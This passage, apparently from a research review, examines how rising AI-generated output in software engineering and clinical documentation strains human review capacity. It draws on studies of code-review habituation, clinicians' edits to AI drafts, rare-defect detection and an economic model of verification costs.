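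The amount of code produced has risen much faster. Contributors at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, infers that coding agents more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic can get done, assuming that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

Epoch AI studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated that, on a small but growing share of days, a contributor's merged changes would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours to write without AI. Counts of merged code don't include review time, and a day's output that would once have taken several days to write can be a lot for a colleague to read.

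### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a mid-sized software company's records to study what happened to code review as output grew. It follows 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year.

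The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably caused a large part of this rise, but not necessarily all of it. The study compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using other developers' output in the same month to adjust for changes that affected everyone. Its main estimate is that AI, at the level of use seen in April 2026, multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5.

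The company's total number of pull requests rose even more, to 3.1 times the earlier level, partly because more people were contributing. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times the earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The pull requests also got longer, with the median rising from 35 to 61 lines.

The company handled most of the difference by moving review to AI. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Applying these percentages to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of who did the reviewing:

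| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People therefore commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. A reviewer can read carefully and still approve without comment, so these figures don't measure how much less closely people looked. A few people reviewed far more than their colleagues.

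Pull requests labeled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer than others to go from first human review to merging, after adjusting for author, month and size. They also received about 9 percent more human comments. For a while, the slowest tenth of all pull requests took 66 hours or more from start to finish. That figure fell in 2026, mainly because more changes bypassed human review. Among pull requests with a written comment, the slowest tenth still took at least 73 hours, compared with about 63 before the increase.

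He and colleagues looked for signs that worse code was getting through and found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undid an earlier one declined slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But bug fixes grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests as a whole, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or new.

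This could mean that much of the earlier human review was unnecessary, or that the AI reviewers were good enough to replace it. But these measures mostly detect code that fails soon and visibly. They are worst at capturing the aspects of quality that tests don't check. For example, a design that makes changes harder for the next three years doesn't show up as a reverted change two weeks later.

The company was an unusually favorable place for AI, with no limits on developers' use of it. Even there, the gains came mostly in newer code. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022, while the estimated 12 percent gain in older ones could be due to chance. This fits the slowdown METR found among developers working on large, mature projects.

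### Why reviewers approve more AI-written code over time

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents in public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. It covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months and compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second half.

The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Most of the other reviews ended in comments without a verdict, so a low approval rate doesn't mean reviewers rejected most of the code. About half of the reviewers became more approving, while 28 percent became less so. Reviewers also left fewer comments on specific lines of code, averaging 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews and 0.79 in the last tenth.

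The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This mostly measures waiting, because it includes time when the reviewer is asleep, in meetings or working through other requests, so it doesn't show that anyone spent longer reading the code.

Better code may explain some of the rise in approval of AI-written code, since the main agents all received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, but they give several reasons to doubt that it explains the whole rise. Approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, and pull requests did not get smaller. In the same projects, approval of human-written code fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

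This evidence doesn't rule out the possibility that the agents' code improved. Reviewers gain experience over time, so the effect of experience is hard to separate from the effect of date. The size of a code change is also a poor guide to its quality. Approval rose only for agents, as would be expected if their code improved and human contributors' code did not.

**Backlog.** Longer waits suggest that reviewers had more to do, as they did at the company with the mandate. A tired reviewer with many requests waiting may approve one that looks fine. But reviewers could also have left AI-written changes until last because they seemed routine. The way a change is described may also affect how quickly reviewers respond. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) studied five coding agents and found faster responses to pull requests with more structured descriptions,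 though those pull requests may also have contained simpler changes. Slower reviews were not significantly more likely to end in approval, so there is little direct evidence that backlog caused the rise.

Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation for rising approval rates, meaning that reviewers inspect code less after many uneventful approvals. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. The researchers argue that if reviewers had only learned to trust the agents, they would have approved more but inspected just as thoroughly.

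That argument is weaker than it looks, because better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. A reviewer with good reason to trust an agent should also inspect its work less, as in Lijo's model.

The study therefore shows that reviewers approved more and commented less, but not that they missed more errors. All three explanations could be partly true, since a backlog gives people a reason to look less closely and better code makes that safer. To separate them, researchers could plant the same known errors in early and late pull requests and see whether the detection rate falls.

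### How reviewers say they divide their time

Reviewers report being stricter with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, who answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. They ranked eight activities by how much time each took, from 1 (most) to 8 (least).

| Activity | Average rank, human-written | Average rank, AI-written |
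|---|---|---|
| Understanding the purpose from the description | 2.98 | 4.01 |
| Reasoning about complicated logic | 3.18 | 3.18 |
| Looking at the surrounding code | 3.86 | 3.42 |
| Checking tests for risky behavior | 3.87 | 3.38 |
| Weighing design and maintainability | 4.75 | 5.30 |
| Writing feedback | 5.25 | 6.06 |
| Running the code | 5.98 | 4.91 |
| Coordinating with other people | 6.12 | 5.74 |

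Running the program and checking its tests rank higher when the code is AI-written, while reading the author's description and weighing the design rank lower. Checking therefore takes a larger share of the effort relative to evaluating. Reviewers may still spend just as long on design, because the rankings are relative and don't measure time. But if total time is fixed, the extra work of establishing that the code runs properly will leave less time for the questions that tests can't answer.

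Reviewers also rely less on tests when deciding whether to approve AI-written code. For human-written code, 41.0 percent said tests of the risky behavior most often convinced them they had checked enough, and 28.5 percent said their own reasoning through the critical cases did. For AI-written code, the figures were 23.8 and 55.2 percent. Some respondents distrusted tests that an AI system had written for its own code. The share who rewrite at least part of the logic to check it was 11.1 percent for human-written code and 20.5 percent for AI-written code. Woods warned about this duplication of work in 1985.

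When part of a change is probably correct but there is no time to verify it, 43.9 percent of respondents would block the change if AI wrote it, compared with 19.4 percent if a human did. Among the 158 people who explained why AI-written code was harder to approve, the most common reason, given by about 40 percent, was that the code was written without knowledge of the project. Such code may duplicate something the project already has, which a reviewer who looks only at the changed files can easily miss.

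These answers seem to conflict with the rising approval rates on GitHub and the silent approvals at the company. The survey asked people what they usually do, and they may have described their standards more accurately than their habits. But reviewers can also be stricter with each AI-written change they examine and still examine a smaller share of them. At the company, AI-written pull requests received slightly more comments than comparable human-written ones, even while the share of all pull requests with any human comment fell by almost half.

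### Demanding work and personal responsibility

*Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich, 2025) studied 22 employees of the software company SAP in test sessions and on ordinary workdays, and showed that AI can affect effort very differently in the two settings. In the test sessions, participants reported a lower workload on the NASA-TLX when they used either GitHub Copilot's chat or its code suggestions than when they worked without AI. Using both on the same task removed the benefit.

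Between the sessions, participants logged 445 tasks from their normal work and used AI for about 27 percent of them. They rated the tasks they did with AI as more mentally demanding than the others, and also felt more productive while doing them.

Brandebusemeyer and colleagues suspect that the extra demand comes from switching between kinds of work and ways of using the AI system. The test sessions were mostly short programming exercises, whereas real tasks depend on a large program and on what colleagues need. Checking AI output may therefore have been harder on a normal workday. But people chose when to use AI at work and may have used it for their hardest tasks. The logs also don't separate checking from the rest of the job, so they can't show that checking made these tasks demanding.

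Interviews suggest one reason why reading AI-written code can be stressful even when nothing is wrong with it. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* draws on 21 interviews at a large Danish software company, a year after the company began promoting AI. Staff described anxiety about being accountable for code they hadn't written. To answer for it, they had to work out what they would normally have learned by writing it.

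Most of them were not opposed to AI, and the strain also affected people who used it heavily. The company made the strain worse by pressing staff to adopt AI, scoring their progress against an "AI maturity model" and leaving some of the rules unclear. The researchers recommend that employers count verification as legitimate work. But under a target like the one for merged pull requests, an hour spent reviewing a colleague's code adds nothing to the reviewer's own total.

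These experiences come from a single company, so they can't show how common such anxiety is. But they suggest that the burden depends on how an employer assigns responsibility as well as on the code itself.

### Rewriting a whole program

Bun is a program that runs and packages software written in JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved its roughly 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days.

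One person could hardly have read all 535,000 lines of code closely in 11 days, so most of the checking had to happen some other way. At one line per second, reading them would take about 149 hours, or more than 13 hours a day.

The Bun rewrite had an unusually clear success criterion: the new program should do what the old one did. Other software had already defined much of that behavior, since Bun aims to be compatible with established JavaScript tools such as Node.js and npm. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) files the project under "conformance suites", which are sets of tests that can run against different versions of the same kind of program. He also mentions trial runs and adversarial review, in which reviewers try to find faults.

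Ordinary use also tested the rewrite. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version of Bun since a release on June 17, 2026. Sumner reported that it started 10 percent faster on Linux but that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison found a Bun version number higher than any official release in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that the new version was already in use. Going unnoticed is close to the definition of success for a rewrite like this, though it would be a bad sign for a new feature.

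Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. An outside team might not have had the same tools or knowledge of the program. Matching the old behavior also doesn't show whether the new code is well organized and easy to change. METR's maintainers cared about those qualities as well, and users can't judge them by running the program.

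An old program is a complete guide to a new one only when the two should behave identically, and most everyday development has less existing behavior to copy. At the company with the mandate, new-feature pull requests per developer roughly doubled. Old tests can show that a new feature hasn't broken the rest of the program, but somebody still has to decide what the feature should do and whether this version is any good.

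## Studies of clinicians reviewing AI-drafted documents

When a patient leaves the hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary for whoever takes over the patient's care. It lists the patient's medications, which a reviewer can compare line by line with the hospital's record. It should also explain why the doctors chose those drugs, what they suspect but haven't confirmed, and what the next doctor should watch for. The reviewer has no record to check when deciding which of these points belong in the summary or how much to say about them.

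Clinicians do both well-defined and ill-defined checking, often within one document. Programmers and managers differ in training, tools and responsibilities as well as in their tasks, so comparing them makes it hard to isolate the effect of the task. Comparing different documents reviewed by the same clinicians, or different sections of one document, avoids much of this problem.

Ambient AI systems, which record a consultation and draft the doctor's note, also involve both kinds of work. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of these systems, points out that a transcript only has to match what people said. Turning it into a note requires judgment about what matters and what to leave out.

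### Time spent writing and reviewing

The largest time saving comes from a study of patient leaflets about jaw joint disorders. In *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials*, Han, Shi and Dai (2026) asked two specialists to turn 15 technical texts into leaflets, which took them an average of 18.5 minutes per text. Reviewing and revising a leaflet that Claude Opus 4.6 had drafted from the same text took 5.1 minutes.

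The shorter time did not lower accuracy. Three other clinicians, who didn't know how each leaflet was produced, gave the reviewed drafts 4.49 out of 5 and the specialists' own leaflets 4.48. Unedited AI drafts scored 3.23, so the five minutes of review raised the score by 1.26 points.

The study probably overestimates the time saved, though. The same two specialists wrote and reviewed leaflets on the same 15 topics, so if they wrote their own versions first, they had already decided what each leaflet should contain when they reviewed the draft. They also reported their own times, and the reviewed leaflets were about 27 percent longer than the drafts, which is a lot of text to add in five minutes. An experienced specialist can also check a leaflet's general advice largely from memory, whereas a discharge summary has to be checked against one patient's record.

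*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot randomized trial at Kyoto University Hospital, which seventeen eye doctors completed. Each wrote a discharge summary and a referral letter for six simulated patients, either from scratch with a template or by editing a draft. An AI system produced the drafts by extracting details from the record and inserting them into the same template. A web application timed the work.

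| Document | Estimated time without AI | Estimated time with a draft | Plausible range for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 446 seconds | 387 seconds | 151 seconds faster to 32 seconds slower |
| Referral letter | 170 seconds | 223 seconds | 7 seconds faster to 113 seconds slower |

Neither difference is statistically significant in the main analysis. In a second analysis, doctors using the drafts were significantly faster on summaries and significantly slower on referrals, but that analysis treated every document as independent. A doctor who works slowly on one summary will probably work slowly on the other five, so 102 summaries from 17 doctors contain much less information than 102 summaries from 102 doctors. The main analysis accounts for this, so it is more reliable.

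Editing a draft may still have been worthwhile because it produced better documents. On a ten-point scale, edited referrals scored 8.0, compared with 6.8 for those written from scratch and 5.3 for unedited drafts. Summaries followed the same order (7.8, 6.9 and 6.0), but the main analysis found no significant difference between edited summaries and those written from scratch. Only one expert graded each case, so the trial can't show whether another expert would have agreed.

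For ambient notes, O'Kane and colleagues report that clinicians in simulations took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. The review gives no time for writing the same notes by hand, so this figure doesn't show whether the drafts saved time. Many before-and-after studies in real clinics found that doctors spent less time on notes once they had an ambient system, but most of these studies had no control group. A trial comparing two commercial systems with usual care found only modest changes, and only one system did better than usual care.

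### Reading and writing times for patient messages

Many patients can write to their doctors through an online portal, and some portals now use AI to draft the doctor's reply. The software records when a doctor opens a message and when they start to write, so researchers can measure reading time and writing time separately.

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 replies in primary care. Some physicians received GPT-4 drafts immediately, some received them later, and others worked without them. Access to drafts increased reading time and made replies longer, but did not change the time physicians spent replying.

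*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* found a similar trade-off in 919 messages from 100 physicians. The times below are medians, so the first two columns don't add up to the third.

| How the physician replied | Reading before acting | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started with a blank reply | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Used the draft and kept at least 10% of it | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds |
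| Used the draft but kept less than 10% of it | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds |

Physicians who used an AI draft spent 19 seconds longer reading and 14 seconds less writing than those who started with a blank reply, but the total times did not differ significantly. Physicians who discarded most of the draft spent extra time reading it and then wrote for longer than those who kept more. But the physicians chose when to use a draft, and may have started with a blank reply when the answer was obvious.

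Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a much larger study, of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. It reports that doctors may spend more time editing AI drafts than writing replies themselves. The underlying paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), estimated the editing load by comparing the content and themes of AI drafts with those of real clinicians' replies, but the researchers did not time any editing. They plan to measure editing time in future work, according to Patient Care Online (2026).

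This kind of estimate can show how often a draft lacks something a doctor would have written, but not whether adding it takes ten seconds or requires a search through the patient's record. The two studies that logged times are therefore better evidence about speed, and neither found that drafts made the whole job significantly longer.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In real-world pilots, few clinicians used the drafts, nearly all drafts needed editing, and measured time savings were inconsistent. Many clinicians still felt less burdened. People doing short tasks with a chatbot also reported less effort even when they were no faster.

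### Clear criteria, length and other explanations

AI drafts saved the most time on leaflets, even though clinicians can disagree about a leaflet's tone, level of detail and choice of examples. If unclear criteria were the main reason that checking takes long, the largest saving should have been on well-defined documents.

Document length explains the pattern better. Drafts saved more than 13 minutes on leaflets that took 18.5 minutes to write. They may have saved a minute on summaries that took about seven minutes, and they saved no measurable time on referrals and messages that took less than three. Reading a draft and comparing it with the facts takes some time even when the document is short, so a doctor who could write three sentences from memory gains little from a draft.

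*Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* supports this explanation because it compared short and long jobs within one type of document. AI reduced writing time by 18 percent for reports that had taken longer without it. For the quicker reports, writing time rose by 13 percent, though this increase could be due to chance. Regression to the mean may exaggerate the contrast, since the researchers grouped the reports by their unassisted times.

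Takayama and colleagues offer an explanation that has more to do with how clear the criteria are. They describe discharge summaries as highly standardized, so extracted facts fit well into a fixed template. Referral letters vary more, and the doctors may have had to rework the drafts to suit their own preferences. The trial can't separate this explanation from the effect of length, because the referrals were also much quicker to write.

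The order of the work could also matter, because every doctor did a patient's summary first and the referral immediately afterward. Doctors without AI had just searched the whole record for the summary, so they could probably write the referral quickly, while doctors with AI might still have had some of the record to read.

Responsibility for a document can also limit how much time AI drafting saves. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases. They changed an estimated 8.3 percent of the content and rated the drafts close to their own usual standard, but did not report a significant time saving. The researchers attribute this to the physicians having to verify the whole report because they would be accountable for it. The light editing may therefore have followed a full check, though it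 can also be a sign of careless review. The physicians judged their own time, and the researchers did not record how thoroughly they checked.

None of these studies timed review of the medication list separately from review of the reasoning. Researchers could compare the two for the same doctor and patient by logging how long the doctor spent on each section of a note.

### What clinicians change

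Edits are less direct evidence about the two kinds of work. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI drafts and final versions of 200 notes from 73 clinicians in 33 specialties at the University of California, Irvine. It sorted 713 edited passages by subject, and a passage could count under several subjects.

| Subject of the edit | Share of edited passages |
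|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medications | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
| Names and other personal details | 8.8% |
| Medical or everyday wording | 7.2% |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |
| Empathy and politeness | 3.1% |

Many of these edits look like corrections of fact. One clinician changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg, and others changed a hospitalization to an emergency department visit or corrected a misspelled name. Edits to how certain a statement sounds involve more judgment. Clinicians changed "due to" to "likely due to", and in one note, after a negative test, replaced a diagnosis of a muscle disease with a suspected drug reaction.

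The table may overstate how much of the editing was fact-checking, because it records what each edit was about and not why the clinician made it. A hand surgeon who adds measurements for each finger is editing clinical facts, but the draft may have contained no error. The surgeon has decided what a colleague in the same specialty would need to know. Clinicians also turned long paragraphs into lists, moved information to other sections and cut repetition, which are forms of integrating.

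Guo and colleagues had no recordings of the visits and did not verify whether the draft or the final version was correct. They also chose only notes that clinicians had edited, so the sample can't show how often clinicians accept a draft unchanged or what they overlook.

In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. The AI drafts were generally accurate, and much of the editing adapted a generic answer to local practice and patients' expectations. Doctors who told the AI system what to change put in less effort than those who edited the text themselves, but this method introduced errors, and each instruction produced new text that needed another check.

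Clinicians also differ from one another more when editing some sections of a note than others. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) measured how much each clinician changed the number of everyday terms in a draft. In the section on the history of the patient's illness, the middle half of clinicians spanned 35.6 terms. The range was 13.5 for the assessment and plan, 7.0 for test results and 3.8 for the physical exam.

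One would expect this if clinicians agree about how to report an exam but differ on how to tell a patient's story. The illness section may also contain more everyday language to change. Specialty didn't explain why some clinicians edited more than others, which suggests that personal standards or habits matter.

### Omissions and the errors that remain

Clinicians add a lot of text to AI drafts. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) analyzed 62,811 note sections, in which clinicians inserted 165,939 sentences (an average of about 2.6 per section), deleted 216,199 and replaced 52,542. Some of the insertions probably repair omissions, while others may be standard wording or information that the clinician never said aloud during the visit.

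Evaluations of the drafts themselves find more omissions than invented statements. O'Kane and colleagues report invented information in 1.47 percent of the sentences in AI-drafted notes, and omissions affecting 3.45 percent of the sentences in the transcripts. However, 44 percent of the invented sentences could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, compared with 16.7 percent of the omissions.

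*Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* summarizes two other evaluations in which omissions also outnumbered invented statements. One found 25 omissions and 2 invented statements in 100 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other found 6 omissions and 1 invented statement in 50 notes by a smaller model.

These figures describe unreviewed drafts. According to O'Kane and colleagues, review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. But they add that omissions may be especially difficult to find, and that serious errors persist even in simulations.

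Counting the omissions that reviewers miss is difficult too. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated 356 AI-drafted notes for omissions and other errors. A physician who attended the visit is well placed to judge completeness, but can report only the omissions they notice. To measure the detection rate, researchers would have to delete known facts from a draft and count how many the physician restores.

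Notes written without AI are incomplete as well. In one study of nurses that O'Kane and colleagues cite, 50.5 percent of the patient problems discussed aloud were missing from the record. In studies that compared AI systems directly with clinicians, the AI systems left out less information but invented more and added more unnecessary detail. A reviewed draft with some omissions may therefore be more complete than the note a clinician would have written without AI.

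### A well-written summary without reasons

Missing reasoning is harder to find by checking a draft against the record than a missing drug or test result. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Reddit. A clinician in inpatient rehabilitation had received an AI-generated discharge summary from another hospital. It was well written and listed the medications the patient had started, but it didn't explain an unusual combination of painkillers or the dose of an anti-seizure drug. It also omitted whether the patient had had a seizure and whether anyone planned to reduce the dose.

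The medication list could have passed a check against the hospital's record, but the clinician already had that record and needed to know why the doctors had made these medication choices. A doctor at the first hospital could have supplied the reasons, but might not have noticed they were missing, because someone who already knows why a patient takes a drug doesn't need the list to explain it.

Atiku and colleagues connect this case to the discharge of newborn babies from intensive care. They analyzed 64 Reddit threads with 2,848 comments, most of which discussed discharge or related nursing work without mentioning AI. In one thread, a parent said that a doctor proposed removing a baby's feeding tube, but the nurses successfully argued for waiting another day. If the nurses' reasons were not in the notes, an AI summary of the notes could not include them, and a reviewer would have to ask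 the nurses.

This is a hypothesis about newborn care, since Atiku and colleagues found almost no discussions that covered AI documentation, newborns and discharge together, and say they did not observe AI-assisted discharge of newborns. Only seven of the threads were mainly about AI documentation or communication. The account of missing reasons is based largely on one person's post and the replies to it.

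Online discussions like these can reveal a problem that researchers haven't thought to measure and suggest how it arises. They can't show how common the problem is, because people choose what to post and may be more likely to write about a bad summary than an adequate one. The researchers could not verify the contributors' jobs or inspect the summary. The case also doesn't show that AI caused the omission, since doctors sometimes leave reasons out of the summaries they write. One contributor pointed out that a generated summary can't be better than the notes it draws on.

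One clinician in the discussions, who always read AI summaries of patient records, checked details and added what was missing, estimated that the tool had at least halved the time the work took. Several others valued a tool that linked each statement to the note it came from. The links speed up checking what a summary contains, but a reader looking for a reason the summary left out still has to search the notes or ask someone who was there.

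## What the cost of checking means for human oversight

Oversight capacity is the amount of AI output that the available people can review to a stated standard in a given time. A clinician who needs four minutes to check a drafted note can check 15 an hour, however many the AI system produces. When output exceeds this capacity, some of it goes unreviewed, or reviewers lower the standard.

### An illustrative day of reviewing

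In this hypothetical example, one reviewer has six hours a day for checking. An AI system produces 40 items a day, and two of them (5 percent) have a serious defect. The reviewer picks items at random, and a full review finds 80 percent of the defects in the items it covers.

If a full review takes 15 minutes, the reviewer covers 24 items, or 60 percent of the output. Those items contain 1.2 defects on average, of which the reviewer finds 0.96, so about one defect a day goes undetected. If a full review takes 60 minutes, perhaps because nobody has settled what a good item looks like, the reviewer covers six items, or 15 percent, and about 1.8 defects a day go undetected.

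| Defects escaping per day | 15-minute reviews | 60-minute reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 40 items, 80% detection | 1.04 | 1.76 |
| 80 items, 80% detection | 3.04 | 3.76 |
| 40 items, 50% detection | 1.40 | 1.85 |
| 80 items, 50% detection | 3.40 | 3.85 |

Doubling the output produces two more defects a day, and two more escape because the reviewer still has only six hours. If the detection rate falls from 80 to 50 percent, about a third more defects escape when reviews are quick, but only 5 percent more when they take an hour. With hour-long reviews, most defects escape because nobody opens the item, so a more accurate reviewer makes little difference. Reviewing all 40 items would take two people if each review lasts 15 minutes and seven if each lasts an hour.

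Better AI doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Suppose an AI system's output doubles while its defect rate halves. It still produces two defects a day, but they are spread over twice as many items, so reviewers who check the same number of items as before miss about 1.5 defects a day instead of 1.0. Naito gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

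The reviewer could instead spend nine minutes on every item. Under Lijo's formula, in which a reviewer finds less with each additional minute of checking, nine minutes is enough to find about 62 percent of defects in items that need 15 minutes for a full review. About 0.8 defects a day would escape, fewer than if the reviewer checked 24 items fully. But the formula assumes that the reviewer starts finding errors immediately. A reviewer who needs 20 minutes just to understand an item, as can happen with ill-defined work, would find nothing by spending nine minutes on each.

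### Limits that extra hours don't remove

More reviewers can cover more items, but they may find far fewer than 80 percent of the defects.

People are more likely to miss things that are rare. In a 2005 visual search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, participants missed 7 percent of targets that appeared half the time and 30 percent of targets that appeared 1 percent of the time, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport security officers are also susceptible. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players searching for illegal items found 92 percent of those that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent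 of the time.

When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them but fewer in total, because there are so few to miss. At Wolfe's rates, 1,000 searches would produce 35 misses when targets are common and three when they are rare. A more accurate AI system should therefore still leave fewer errors per item after review. But finding each error takes the reviewer much longer. In the example with 15-minute reviews, finding one defect takes about six hours. If the defect rate fell from 5 to 0.5 percent, it would take about 63 hours, or 100 if the detection rate also fell to 50 percent.

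Slowing down doesn't reliably help people find rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing slower responses and having two people search together. Only bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

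People also get worse at detecting a rare signal the longer they monitor for it, according to the vigilance research summarized in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). However, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that classic vigilance experiments used signals that appeared only briefly, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the viewer moves on. An AI-written report also remains available, so the findings on rare targets in images are probably the better guide. Even these may not transfer well to ill-defined work because, unlike someone searching a suitcase for a knife, the manager reading teamwork advice may not know what a mistake would look like.

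People can also become less careful when AI output passes an automated check, although the evidence is indirect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, defective in a way that made the automated checks fail, or defective in a way the checks didn't catch. Participants readily noticed the defects that made the checks fail, but they often missed the others while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic tests that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

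The experiment had no condition without automated checks, so it can't show whether people were less careful because the output had passed those checks or whether the silent defects were just harder to see. In the researchers' earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one person said that discovering an invented citation "snapped me out of it". Users of a system that rarely fails visibly will get few such reminders. Habituation could also make people less careful when they review code from the same agents for months.

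Finally, a reviewer may lack the skill to judge the work. *Managing Verification Debt* notes that a claim an expert can assess in minutes may take a novice days, and a researcher from another field may be unable to assess it at all. Giving an unqualified reviewer twice as much time won't necessarily help them catch more errors.

### Cheaper automation and scarce verification

If checking stays expensive while AI output gets cheaper, organizations will be tempted to use more of it unchecked. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn this idea into a model of the whole economy. They express the cost of automating a task as

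*c*<sub>A</sub> = *H* / [*K* × (*A* + *P*)]

where *H* is the task's complexity, *K* is computing power, *A* is public knowledge and *P* is an organization's private knowledge. The cost of verifying the result is

*c*<sub>H</sub> = *w* × *t* / *S*

where *w* is the reviewer's wage, *t* is the time until the real outcome becomes known, and *S* is the reviewer's experience.

Doubling computing power halves the first cost and leaves the second unchanged. The delay *t* can be milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches and years for a venture capital investment. Experience helps people predict the outcome without waiting for it, but experienced people cost more. A reviewer who judges twice as quickly and earns three times as much makes verification 50 percent more expensive.

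In the model, automating a task is worthwhile when the cost of doing so, *c*<sub>A</sub>, is below the human wage, and verifying the result is worthwhile when the cost of verification, *c*<sub>H</sub>, is below its value. Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can verify affordably. They expect the gap to widen. They also expect firms to use AI for tasks that people can't affordably verify, because the firms keep the gains while much of the harm falls on others. A worker who loses less from a failure than the employer does has a similar reason not to check.

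The gap can understate the problem because it compares totals. Suppose AI can affordably do 60 percent of tasks and people can affordably verify 50 percent. The gap is 10 percentage points, but the two groups may contain different tasks. The share of tasks that AI can affordably do but people can't affordably verify could be anywhere from 10 to 50 percent, depending on how much the groups overlap.

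One reply is that better specifications, automated tests and AI checkers are making verification easier too. In the Bun rewrite, for example, one engineer could rely on existing tests instead of reading all the code. Catalini and colleagues avoid part of this objection by counting a check as execution, not verification, once it becomes measurable, as when a program passes a unit test. By that definition, automated tests could take over nine tenths of the checking on a project without making verification any less scarce. The remaining tenth could still hold up the project, but the total effort of checking would have fallen a great deal.

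AI checkers are harder to assess. In the illustrative example with hour-long reviews, an AI checker that found and fixed half of all defects before the reviewer started would cut the number of missed defects from 1.76 to 0.88 a day. Without the AI checker, it would take nearly five human reviewers to achieve the same result. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that AI works well as an additional check because its errors are largely unrelated to human lapses in attention, but Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence because the systems share blind spots.

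An AI checker doesn't tire after 200 reports, so it may catch errors that a tired person misses, but it may also accept the same bad assumption as the model that wrote the report. The benefit shrinks if the human reviewer relaxes because the checker has already approved the work. Naito adds that someone has to verify the AI's verification, and that this chain of checks ends with an accountable person whose time is limited.

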